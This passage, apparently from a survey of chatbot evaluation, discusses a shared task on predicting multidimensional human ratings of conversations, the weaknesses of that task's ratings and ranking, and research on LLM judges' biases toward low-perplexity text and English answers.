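Scoring a conversation on separate qualities is also hard. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to predict human ratings of open-domain conversations on ten qualities, including empathy, trust and curiosity. Entrants could only use models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The team's prompted language models correlated only modestly with the human ratings but came second, behind the organisers'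 own prompted model. The smaller networks the team trained on ratings did well on the development data but worse on the final test, much as ADEM had done worse with unfamiliar chatbots.

The human ratings in this competition were a weak standard. Each conversation in the main data set had a single rater, and raters scored some qualities out of 100 in the training data but out of 10 in the test. The organisers also ranked entries by the absolute value of their correlations with the human ratings, so an entry that scored conversations highest when people disliked them could have ranked as high as one that agreed with people.

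Judges have biases that the average agreement doesn't show. Some prefer text that they wrote themselves. One proposed explanation is that they prefer text with a low perplexity, which they find easy to predict. If this were the only reason for their preferences, using a judge would be little more than an indirect way of computing generative perplexity.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* with pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they compared how strongly the judge preferred one answer with the difference in perplexity that the same judge assigned to the two. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so judges tended to prefer the more predictable answer, but the difference in perplexity accounted for only roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in their preferences. These were exam answers, so the share could be different in conversation.

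Zhou and colleagues found that most judges also favoured answers in English over answers in another language, and that perplexity did not fully explain this bias. The judges were less accurate in African languages than in European ones. A developer who relied on such a judge could therefore make a chatbot worse for Swahili speakers while its score improved.

Researchers can detect an error like this only through people's own ratings, so they still treat those ratings as the standard despite their faults. They also need to keep rechecking a judge against them. A judge that matched Arena's voters perfectly in 2023 would have been too lenient a year later, when people rejected both answers from unchanged models about 50% more often.
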